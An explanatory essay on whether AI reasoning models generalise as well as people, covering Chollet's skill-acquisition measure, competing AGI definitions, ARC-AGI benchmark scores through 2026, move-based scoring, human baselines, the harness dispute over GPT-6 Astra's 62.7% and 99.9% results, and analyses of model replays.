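# Will AI Reasoning Models Come to Generalise as Well as People, and How Would We Know?

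## What the gap is and what would count as closing it

Generalisation is the ability to do well on tasks that differ from those one has learned from. Someone who learned to drive in a small hatchback can usually drive a hired van, even though no lesson covered vans. Computer scientists use the word in much the same sense, for how well a program handles cases absent from its training. For decades programs worked well only on new cases that closely resembled the old ones. People pick up an unfamiliar game in a few minutes, while programs that played games at a high level had needed more practice than a human lifetime allows. In 2026 the best AI systems reached or passed human scores on tests built to show this difference, but the systems' developers, the test designers and the sceptics disagree about what that proves. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "closing the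 gap" means. The phrase has at least four meanings, and a system can satisfy one while falling far short of the others.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the basic vocabulary in 1943, when he divided general intelligence into two kinds. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge, as when a traveller works out how to use a ticket machine in a language she can't read by pressing buttons and watching the screen. Crystallised intelligence is the use of what one already knows. An accountant uses it to fill in a tax form she has filled in every spring for twenty years.

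The same question can test recall or reasoning, depending on who answers it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives the example of whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no two linked points match. A theorem states that this is impossible exactly when the network contains a loop with an odd number of links. Someone who knows the theorem only has to look for such a loop, while someone who doesn't has to reason the answer out. An examiner who sees only the answer cannot tell which of these the person did.

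### Why skill is not enough

François Chollet, then at Google, framed the current debate in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks. We can reasonably infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. The inference fails for a machine, because its makers can get it to play equally well without giving it those abilities. Building IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, taught researchers how to build a chess program but not much about the mind.

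Developers can "buy" skill, in Chollet's word, with prior knowledge or training data. With prior knowledge, an engineer solves the problem and writes the solution into the program. For training data, Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores a vast number of situations, each with the right action, and answers a new situation by copying the action from the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, such a table could master any video game but would generalise only to situations very similar to those it had stored. His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could only handle a restricted version of the game with 16 of more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found strategies that beat it reliably.

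All this described the systems of 2019. Chollet allowed that later methods derived from deep learning might generalise more strongly, but he wanted researchers to measure this rather than infer it from high scores. He distinguished degrees of generalisation to specify what they should measure.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing uncertain | A noughts-and-crosses program that runs through every position |
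| Local ("robustness") | New instances of a familiar task, after many examples of it | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad ("flexibility") | Unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks | A robot that makes coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans, and possibly other intelligent species |

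Chollet added the condition that a task must be new to the system's developer as well as to the system. He calls the ability to handle such tasks developer-aware generalisation. Without this condition, an engineer who has studied a type of IQ question could write a program that solves new questions of that type, and its success would reflect the engineer's intelligence. He also denies that people are general in any absolute sense. They do nearly as well as possible at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but do worse than a very crude rule of thumb when asked for the longest route. He uses "general" to mean general over the tasks that belong to human life.

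### Chollet's measure

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. With some of the indices dropped, his formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\,\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $I$ is the system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks, and $\operatorname{Avg}_T$ is the average over each task $T$ in that range.
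- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task. $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator puts on solving it, which can be zero for tasks of no human interest.
- $C$ is a curriculum, one possible course of training on the task. The sum $\sum_C$ runs over those curricula that bring the system up to $\theta_T$, and $p_C$ is the probability of each. A system that learns the task only some of the time therefore scores lower.
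- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, $P$ is prior knowledge and $E$ is experience.

Chollet puts difficulty, priors and experience on one scale by using a quantity from theoretical computer science, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Each is measured as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. $P$ is the share of that program which the system already contains at the start. $E$ adds up the relevant information that each step of training offers and the system does not yet have, so a slow learner that needs the same lesson ten times has a higher $E$. $GD$ is the share still missing given both the system's starting state and the simplest program that gets every training example right.

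One of his examples shows why that last quantity need not be zero. Three points lie on a line, with −0.75 labelled false and both 0.15 and −0.1 labelled true. A learner sees only −0.75 and 0.15. The simplest rule that fits them is "true if greater than zero", which gets −0.1 wrong. A larger program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Handling unseen cases can therefore take a larger program than fitting the past data requires.

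Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with $GD$ = 0.6, and each starts with $P$ = 0.2 (the numbers are invented). The first needs $E$ = 0.2 and the second needs $E$ = 1.0. The fraction is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the first and 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 for the second, so on this measure the first is three times as intelligent, even though they reached the same skill.

Nobody can calculate such numbers for a real system, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. In practice, for a fair comparison, the two parties should face the same range of tasks, aim at a fixed level of skill that both can reach, and start from similar priors. One then compares how much experience each needs. Chollet proposes using the priors that developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, which are basic expectations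 about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition built around Chollet's tests, says that children typically acquire these before the age of four and that all humans share them.

One of these rules, as Chollet wrote it, is that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. A language model trained on a large part of the web has far more extensive priors than a four-year-old, so on a strict reading the rule would exclude every model that people now want to compare. Test designers try to get round this by building tasks on which the extra knowledge should be useless. Whether they have succeeded is an empirical question, and much of the later argument depends on the answer.

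Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency is also open to question. In *On a Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary in dialogue form, one speaker doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to such efficiency, but grants that the efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence (*On a measure of intelligence* (2024)).

Chollet wanted a definition of intelligence that researchers could act on, and he does not claim that his is the only correct one. A system that reached human level on his measure would have matched people at learning, but not necessarily in everything else the word "intelligence" covers.

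### Reasoning models

A large language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed), to work through a problem at length before answering. Arkoudas and Batzoglou count OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, and the Claude and Gemini families as reasoning models, and note that the extra work makes each answer more expensive.

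Adapting to a task at test time means whatever a system does to fit itself to a problem after first seeing it. A reasoning model does this in writing, without changing its stored parameters. It guesses the rule, checks the guess against the examples, and tries another if the guess fails. Test-time training instead changes the parameters by briefly training the system on the new task's few examples before it answers. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, credits test-time reasoning with the first signs of fluid intelligence in systems built on language models. The foundation says that without it, such models only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data.

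### Three definitions of AGI

The foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, maintains the ARC-AGI tests. These are the successors to a set of coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet published with his 2019 paper. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It uses the term "residual gap" for what still separates current AI from AGI, and describes this gap as a moving target that requires new tests as models improve.

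*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Ten abilities count for 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

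Chollet argued in 2019 that tests of general AI should leave out crystallised abilities such as reading and writing, but Hendrycks and colleagues give reading and writing a tenth of the total score and general knowledge another tenth. The component closest to Chollet's concern is on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 earned 7 points out of 10 but none for inferring an unstated sorting rule from right-or-wrong feedback. A model could gain many points on this scale without learning anything faster than before. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against relying on the total, because a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, praises their definition for naming its human standard precisely but criticises it for leaving open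 whether performance under prompting is enough.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which AGI matters less, but the old definition remains influential. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* rejects it as a measure of intelligence, arguing that developers can buy skill at work as they can buy skill at chess. A company with enough money could collect data and build practice environments for one occupation after another until its system outperformed people at most paid work, but that system might still learn the next occupation far more slowly than a trainee would. Conversely, a newly built machine that learned exactly as fast as a person would be no use to an employer until someone had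 taught it a job.

### Four ways to read "the gap has closed"

The simplest definition of closing the gap is score parity, where a model matches a stated human score on an existing test. Score parity is easy to check, but it is only as informative as the test. In January 2025, after OpenAI's o3 had done well on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet wrote that passing the test demonstrates "non-zero fluid intelligence" but shows rather little about how close a system is to human intelligence (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

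Efficiency parity is a stricter standard, which requires the model to learn a task with no more examples, actions or other stated resources than people need to learn the same task. This reading is closest to Chollet's theory, and ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the tests, applies it by counting the moves a player makes in an unfamiliar game.

Under the test-maker's criterion, the gap is closed when nobody can build new tasks that ordinary people solve and AI systems do not, so no single test can settle the question. ARC Prize designs its tests on the principle "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", and once its designers run out of ideas for such tasks, they can no longer point to a remaining gap. The weakness of this criterion is that it requires showing that no such tasks can be built, so any verdict depends on how hard people have looked for them.

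Another kind of parity is in open-ended learning over weeks or months, such as an apprentice or a new employee does. Chollet's formula does not cover this, because the system returns to its starting state before each new task, though he mentions that the formula could be extended to lifelong learning. The score of zero that Hendrycks and colleagues recorded for memory storage is more directly relevant. They acknowledge that developers can compensate by letting a model take in very long texts at once, but argue that this fails for work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

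These can differ widely. Suppose a developer wants to top a puzzle test. The developer has a model write new puzzles in the style of the public ones, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on those that pass, repeating this until the model has practised on several million. (The ARC Prize Foundation describes such a loop and believes something like it happened with its first two tests, by accident or design.) The finished system reaches score parity, scoring 88% on the hidden puzzles, where a panel of ordinary people scored 80%.

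Next, somebody swaps the grids for short tunes that follow a rule. People learn the rule from three examples but the system needs four hundred, so it lacks efficiency parity. A designer then spends a week making puzzles of a kind the system was never trained on. Most people solve them and the system solves none, however many examples it gets, so the gap is open by the test-maker's criterion. Finally, an insurer has the system handle claims alongside a person who started the same day. Three months later the person has learned which garages pad their invoices, but the system handles each claim much as it did in the first week because it retains nothing between sessions.

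These readings can't be ranked so that meeting a stricter one always means meeting the looser ones. A system might solve every puzzle that anyone can devise for ordinary people but take fifty times as many moves as they do on each, which would meet the test-maker's criterion without matching human efficiency. Whether that criterion also covers learning over months depends on whether a three-month apprenticeship counts as a task.

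### Which humans, and with what resources

Each of these readings compares a machine with people, so its meaning depends on which people are chosen. In ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could qualify if at least two of them independently finished it. When the foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, not that an average person would solve them all. To set its standard for efficiency, the benchmark ranks only the people who completed a given level, from fewest moves to most, and uses the upper-median player (the third-best, if four or five finished).

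People's results vary a great deal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ten players for one game, of whom two cleared all six levels and three cleared only one. In another game, nine of the ten players listed cleared all nine levels. A model that matched the official standard on the first game would be well ahead of most people who played it.

Other definitions compare AI with different people. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension they test, which is a much higher bar than a college degree. OpenAI's Charter refers only to "humans" and doesn't specify whether that means the average worker in a job or the best one.

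It is also unsettled which resources to count. Chollet's formula counts information, and he lists computation, time, energy and risk as other resources one could reasonably economise on. ARC-AGI-3 uses the number of moves as a single measure for all of them. It does not count reasoning between moves, so a model can generate hundreds of pages of it before each move without losing a point. A person's thinking isn't counted either, but it uses far less text. The test also ignores the model's training and the person's childhood and evolutionary history. Chollet's formula would count the relevant part of that history for both, but a test has no way to do this, so a model and a person can tie on moves despite unequal starting points. It isn't obvious which of them has the head start, since the model's training covers more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, while the person has spent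 years handling real objects.

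## Scores on the ARC-AGI tests, set against human results

Chollet published his coloured-grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in just over five months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the 62.7% score. It also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness, the software that feeds a model the task, passes on its actions and manages what it remembers. Interpreting these percentages requires knowing how ARC Prize turns moves into a score and which people it measured.

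### From coloured grids to games without instructions

A task in ARC-AGI-1 has a few pairs of grids and then one grid without a partner. Each grid is at most 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours, and a single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair has green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grid, the closed outlines are filled with yellow and the others are still empty. The solver has to notice that the gap matters and then draw the missing grid cell by cell. People take about 30 seconds on an average task, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical paper on the newest test. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and a program that needs thousands of examples to find a pattern can't learn the rule from a handful.

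ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules more complex. A task may require several rules in sequence, or use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to work out. In another invented example, a strip along the edge of the grid shows three small shapes in different colours, with larger grey copies scattered below. The solver must paint each copy the colour of its match in the strip, then rotate it a quarter turn if it touches a border. Anyone can follow such a rule once somebody explains it, but an average ARC-AGI-2 task takes people about 300 seconds, ten times as long as one from the first test.

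ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games and took away the examples. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one of the games, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player presses a key, sees which patch of colour moves and concludes that she controls it. She then has to guess where it should go, and learns that she guessed right only when the level ends. After finding her way around the maze, she also has to work out how combat works and where the patrols will be on the next turn. Nothing moves while she thinks, so quick reflexes don't help.

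In the games, unlike the grid puzzles, the player has to gather the evidence and find the goal as well as infer the rules. ARC Prize excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and gave every game at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial. Its developers tested pairs of games and considered them too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also tested the games with random play and wanted it to clear a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they tolerated lucky wins on the tutorial levels.

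The foundation also changed what it publishes. It believed that models had trained on large numbers of tasks similar to those in its first two tests, which is easy to do when the public tasks resemble the hidden ones. In ARC-AGI-2, public tasks outnumbered private ones by roughly ten to one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are for testing commercial models ("semi-private") and half are for competitions. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and are designed to use different mechanics.

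### Scores by date

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first competition on ARC-AGI-1. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. This approach dominated for the next three years. Test-time training raised the best competition score to 53.5% in 2024. On 20 December of that year, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's o3.

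Scores started again near zero on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC Prize compared the major reasoning models in June 2025, the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, scored 8.6%. A team from Nvidia won that year's competition with 24%, using a small model that it had trained on artificial puzzles. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, compared that score with the results of ARC Prize's human testers.

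For ARC-AGI-3, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the scores of the models just before Astra.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner (brute-force search) | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry (test-time training) | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Competition winner (Nvidia) | 24% |
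| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (as rescored in April) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

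The scores in the last column are not all directly comparable. On the first two tests, the score is the percentage of tasks solved, but on ARC-AGI-3 it also depends on how many moves the player used. Competition entries are also a different kind of system from commercial models, because teams must publish their code to win a prize.

Astra already has successors. *AI #192*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, covered Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and by December *AI #197* was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. A newer model can't visibly improve on 99.9%, so only the Standard harness can still show a difference between models that do this well.

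Outside teams have meanwhile built their own agents and run them on the public games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) presents SARBLOH, which scored 59.4% in one run and 63.5% in another with a briefing and a map. ARC Prize keeps such results off its official leaderboard because developers can study the public games. To demonstrate this problem, it built a harness containing as much human knowledge as possible. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists that harness at 95.3%.

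The ARC Prize Foundation's 2026 competition offers $2 million in prizes, including, for the first time, awards for the best open-source entries at interim stages. The foundation has given out the first of these for ARC-AGI-3, worth $37,500.

### How long each test lasted

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI models for about five years, from 2019 until o3's result in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for about nine months, from 24 March 2025 until GPT-5.2's result. For ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, the period was a little over five months if the 99.9% score counts. On the Standard harness, however, Astra still missed more than a third of the points.

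The three end dates mark different achievements. GPT-5.2 still failed nearly half of ARC-AGI-2, while Astra left almost nothing unsolved. If every test required a near-perfect score, ARC-AGI-2 would have lasted longer and the drop to five months would be steeper. The comparison would be very different if the system had to be cheap and open-source, because nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize in ARC Prize's 2024 and 2025 competitions.

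### How moves become a percentage

ARC Prize scores each level of a game by comparing the model's moves with a human baseline. If the baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ moves and the model took $a_l$, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

A level the model does not complete scores zero. The formula in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of up to 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give the maximum as 115%.

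Suppose the human baseline is 20 moves. A model that takes 200 moves has a ratio of 0.1 and would score 1%. A model that takes 40 moves would score 25%, and one that takes 25 would score 64%. A model scores 100% at 20 moves and reaches the cap at 18. In official runs, ARC Prize stops the model at five times the baseline to save money, so the 200-move attempt would end at move 100 and score nothing. The lowest score for completing a level is therefore 4%.

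The level scores then go into a weighted average, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the model completes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops a model from making up for uncleared levels by finishing the others in very few moves. A model that clears four levels out of five can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all games.

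The rule makes steady progress look sudden. If four successive models cleared the 20-move level in 200, 100, 50 and 25 moves, their scores without the cut-off would be 1%, 4%, 16% and 64%. The last step would add 48 points, though each model needed half as many moves as the one before.

Clearing more levels has probably mattered more to scores than saving moves. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they grasp it, to use about as many moves as people, though it had expected them to waste moves at first. SARBLOH fits this pattern. In the run that scored 59.4%, it cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, typically in 0.77 times the human number of moves.

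A model must clear each level to reach the next, and the later levels count for most of the score, so a modest gain in reliability can also cause a large jump in score. Suppose a game has seven levels and a model plays at human pace whenever it understands a level. If it has a 50% chance of understanding each level, its expected score is about 7%. At 80% the expected score is 35%, and at 90% it is 60%. These figures assume that success on one level doesn't change the chance of success on the next, which is unrealistic, but they are close to the 7.8%, 30% and 62.7% in the table.

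By the same arithmetic, clearing only the tutorial level of a seven-level game at human pace earns 1/28 of the points, or 3.6%. A model that averaged 0.50% at launch was mostly failing the tutorials or completing them very slowly.

The current rules date from 14 April 2026, three weeks after the launch. The Decoder reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and that no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize found two faults with these rules. In at least one game, an early choice that players had to make without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so one person's lucky run could set an unfair standard. Because of the cap, a player could also beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still finish below 100%. The foundation therefore moved the baseline to the median of the players who completed the level and raised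 the cap to 115%. It estimates that this added about half a percentage point to both human and AI scores.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize tested both newer benchmarks on members of the public. For ARC-AGI-2, it tested more than 400 people without special training, in large sessions two to three months apart, to make sure that people could solve every task. This does not mean that most people solved each task. The LessWrong post on the ARC-AGI-2 baseline discusses tasks for which only two to five of nine people found the intended solution, and raises the question of why the human results are so low.

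For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation ran smaller sessions several times a week at a centre in San Francisco. It didn't tell participants that the test was related to AI. Each person had 90 minutes and played about nine games on average, with one attempt at each. Staff asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. The foundation paid a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game solved. The technical paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, while the foundation's post on the study gives 458 participants.

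The post also shows how often people finished the 25 public games, which ARC Prize made easier than the hidden ones. The attempts in its table add up to 342, of which 145 (42%) cleared every level. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of the fourteen who played bp35 did. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

ARC Prize reworked any game that fewer than two people finished, so the 100% human score was a requirement for including a game, not a measurement of people's ability. A typical participant played about nine games in a session and did not see most of the test. ARC Prize did not ask any one person to finish nearly every game, as a model must to score near 100%.

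The 42% may also understate what people can do. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, well short of the time limit, which suggests that many players gave up when they might have got further. They had some reason to move on, since each solved game paid the same and the next might be easier. But the foundation left out sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, and it didn't count attempts of 30 moves or fewer. These exclusions must have raised the success rate.

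### Astra beside the human players

With the Provider Adapter harness and the maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level. ARC Prize concluded that, by the test's measure, Astra had matched and surpassed people in efficiency. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to continue to distinguish people from AI.

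The baseline for each level includes only players who completed it, so few people count towards it on the last level of a hard game. Only two people completed the final level of bp35, and under ARC Prize's rule for even numbers, the baseline there is the higher of their two move counts. The people Astra beat on most late levels had therefore already got further than many of the other participants.

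The way the study paid participants works in Astra's favour, because they earned $5 for finishing a game and nothing for finishing it in few moves. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, so trying things out is often easier for a person than thinking them through. A bonus for using fewer moves might have lowered the human move counts, though nobody knows by how much. Some players chose to restart levels to find a shorter solution even without one.

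### The dispute over 62.7% and 99.9%

The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so the full history of a game soon becomes too long for a model to take in at once. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes for itself, so any reasoning left out of them is lost. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue (known as compaction).

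ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games. Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
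| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher at the lowest effort setting than in the Standard harness at the highest. Keeping track of the game evidently mattered more than thinking longer about each move. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

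ARC Prize at first refused to use special harnesses for official scores because, it said, a truly general system would not need outside help with each new task. It also had evidence that scores achieved with such help can mislead. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another. The foundation attributed the gain to the human work that went into the harness and did not expect it to carry over to unfamiliar games.

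OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued the opposite in July, before Astra came out. The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but did badly on these games. When it switched on retained reasoning and compaction, the scores tripled. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of the game cd82, but Sol cleared all six levels with the new settings. Eight of the eleven people who tried the game had also cleared all six.

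The foundation's objection to the Duke harness does not apply to OpenAI's settings, which contain no advice about the games and, as TNW points out, are documented features that any developer can use. But the settings make scores harder to compare. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, although the model's official score was about 30%.

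ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the foundation still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows what a model can do with the setup its developer intended. It is also fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing tu93 remembers why she went left two moves ago without writing it down, and a model that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap that no human participant had. The 62.7% is the better guide to how much Astra improved on earlier models.

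ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI on the basis of either score. It describes the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of what people deal with. Mike Knoop, the foundation's co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

### Complaints about the comparison with people

Some readers thought from the start that ARC Prize had biased the comparison in favour of people. On LessWrong, momom2 likened the claim that people solve 100% and AI less than 1% to p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. momom2 complained that the foundation picked games that people had solved, took its baseline from those who succeeded, and never showed what an average person would score. The cap also hides any performance far above the human level.

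Chollet had answered similar criticism on Hacker News, posting as fchollet. He said that the scoring rule penalises blind trial and error and resembles a standard measure in robot navigation. He also said that many of the participants were unemployed or underemployed, and contrasted them with the PhD-level experts who set the human standard on many other AI tests. That is a good reply to the suspicion that ARC Prize had recruited unusually clever people. It doesn't answer momom2's point about selection after the fact, which the 42% success rate on the public games supports. This selection made the standard harder for AI to reach, so it gives no reason to doubt Astra's result, but it does suggest that models overtook the average participant some time before they reached the official baseline.

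Another worry is that people and models don't get the same instructions. ARC Prize replies that both received the same prompt and the same list of available actions, and that neither knew whose test it was. The models' prompt in the technical paper contains little beyond the statement that this is a game and the goal is to win. But people saw coloured pictures, while a model may receive the same frame as a grid of numbers. ARC Prize argues that this difference in format isn't what holds models back, because Opus 4.6 did well on one game in the same format once it had the Duke harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* disagrees, arguing that perception, rather than planning, decides how well a model does.

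The hardest complaint to dismiss is that the score doesn't count computation between moves. A model with programming tools can build a copy of the game and search for solutions there before making its next real move. Astra did something like this in a separate trial with a harness called PRO-LONG. ARC Prize warns against comparing that trial with the human results, because the human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. The foundation defends counting moves by saying that it wants to measure how much experience a player needs, and that moves can be counted in the same way for people and machines.

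The foundation does publish what each run cost, and people are still much cheaper. The fixed fee it pays human participants works out at $12.78 per game attempted. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, roughly 27 times as much. Most of the human fee pays for a person's time and willingness to turn up. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a brain would use on one game costs less than a tenth of a cent.

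## How models reach their answers

A score on ARC-AGI-3 measures how many levels a player cleared and in how many moves, but not what the player understood. Two players with equal scores may do very differently on the next game, because one may have worked out the rule while the other cleared the level through a lucky misreading that will probably fail when the level changes. Researchers have investigated what models understand mainly by reading what they write as they work and by changing task details that shouldn't matter.

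### What went wrong in the replays

ARC-AGI-3 saves a replay of each game, with every move and any reasoning the model writes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 of these replays, from two models that both scored below 0.5%. ARC Prize wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding assistants compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

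The most common error was identifying what an action does without working out how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player has a container of paint and must reproduce a target shown in the top-left corner. Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key rotates the container, and by step 6 that another pours or dips the paint. It had the two facts it needed but never combined them into a plan to turn the container to match the target and then dip it, and it scored 0%.

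GPT-5.5 made a different mistake on cd82, treating the game as a sand simulation or as Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colours. Both models often likened an unfamiliar game to one in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, and then wasted moves on actions that would have worked in that game.

Models also cleared levels without learning from them. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 moves while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The mistake did not matter there, but level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept clicking each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

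Opus and GPT-5.5 had different weaknesses. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, Opus identified the mirroring by step 4 and cleared level 1. At step 227, on level 2, it discovered that the mirror's axis could move, but then invented rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirroring, but kept returning to ideas from Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of acting on it. ARC Prize concluded that Opus tends to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often produces the right idea among several but doesn't commit to it.

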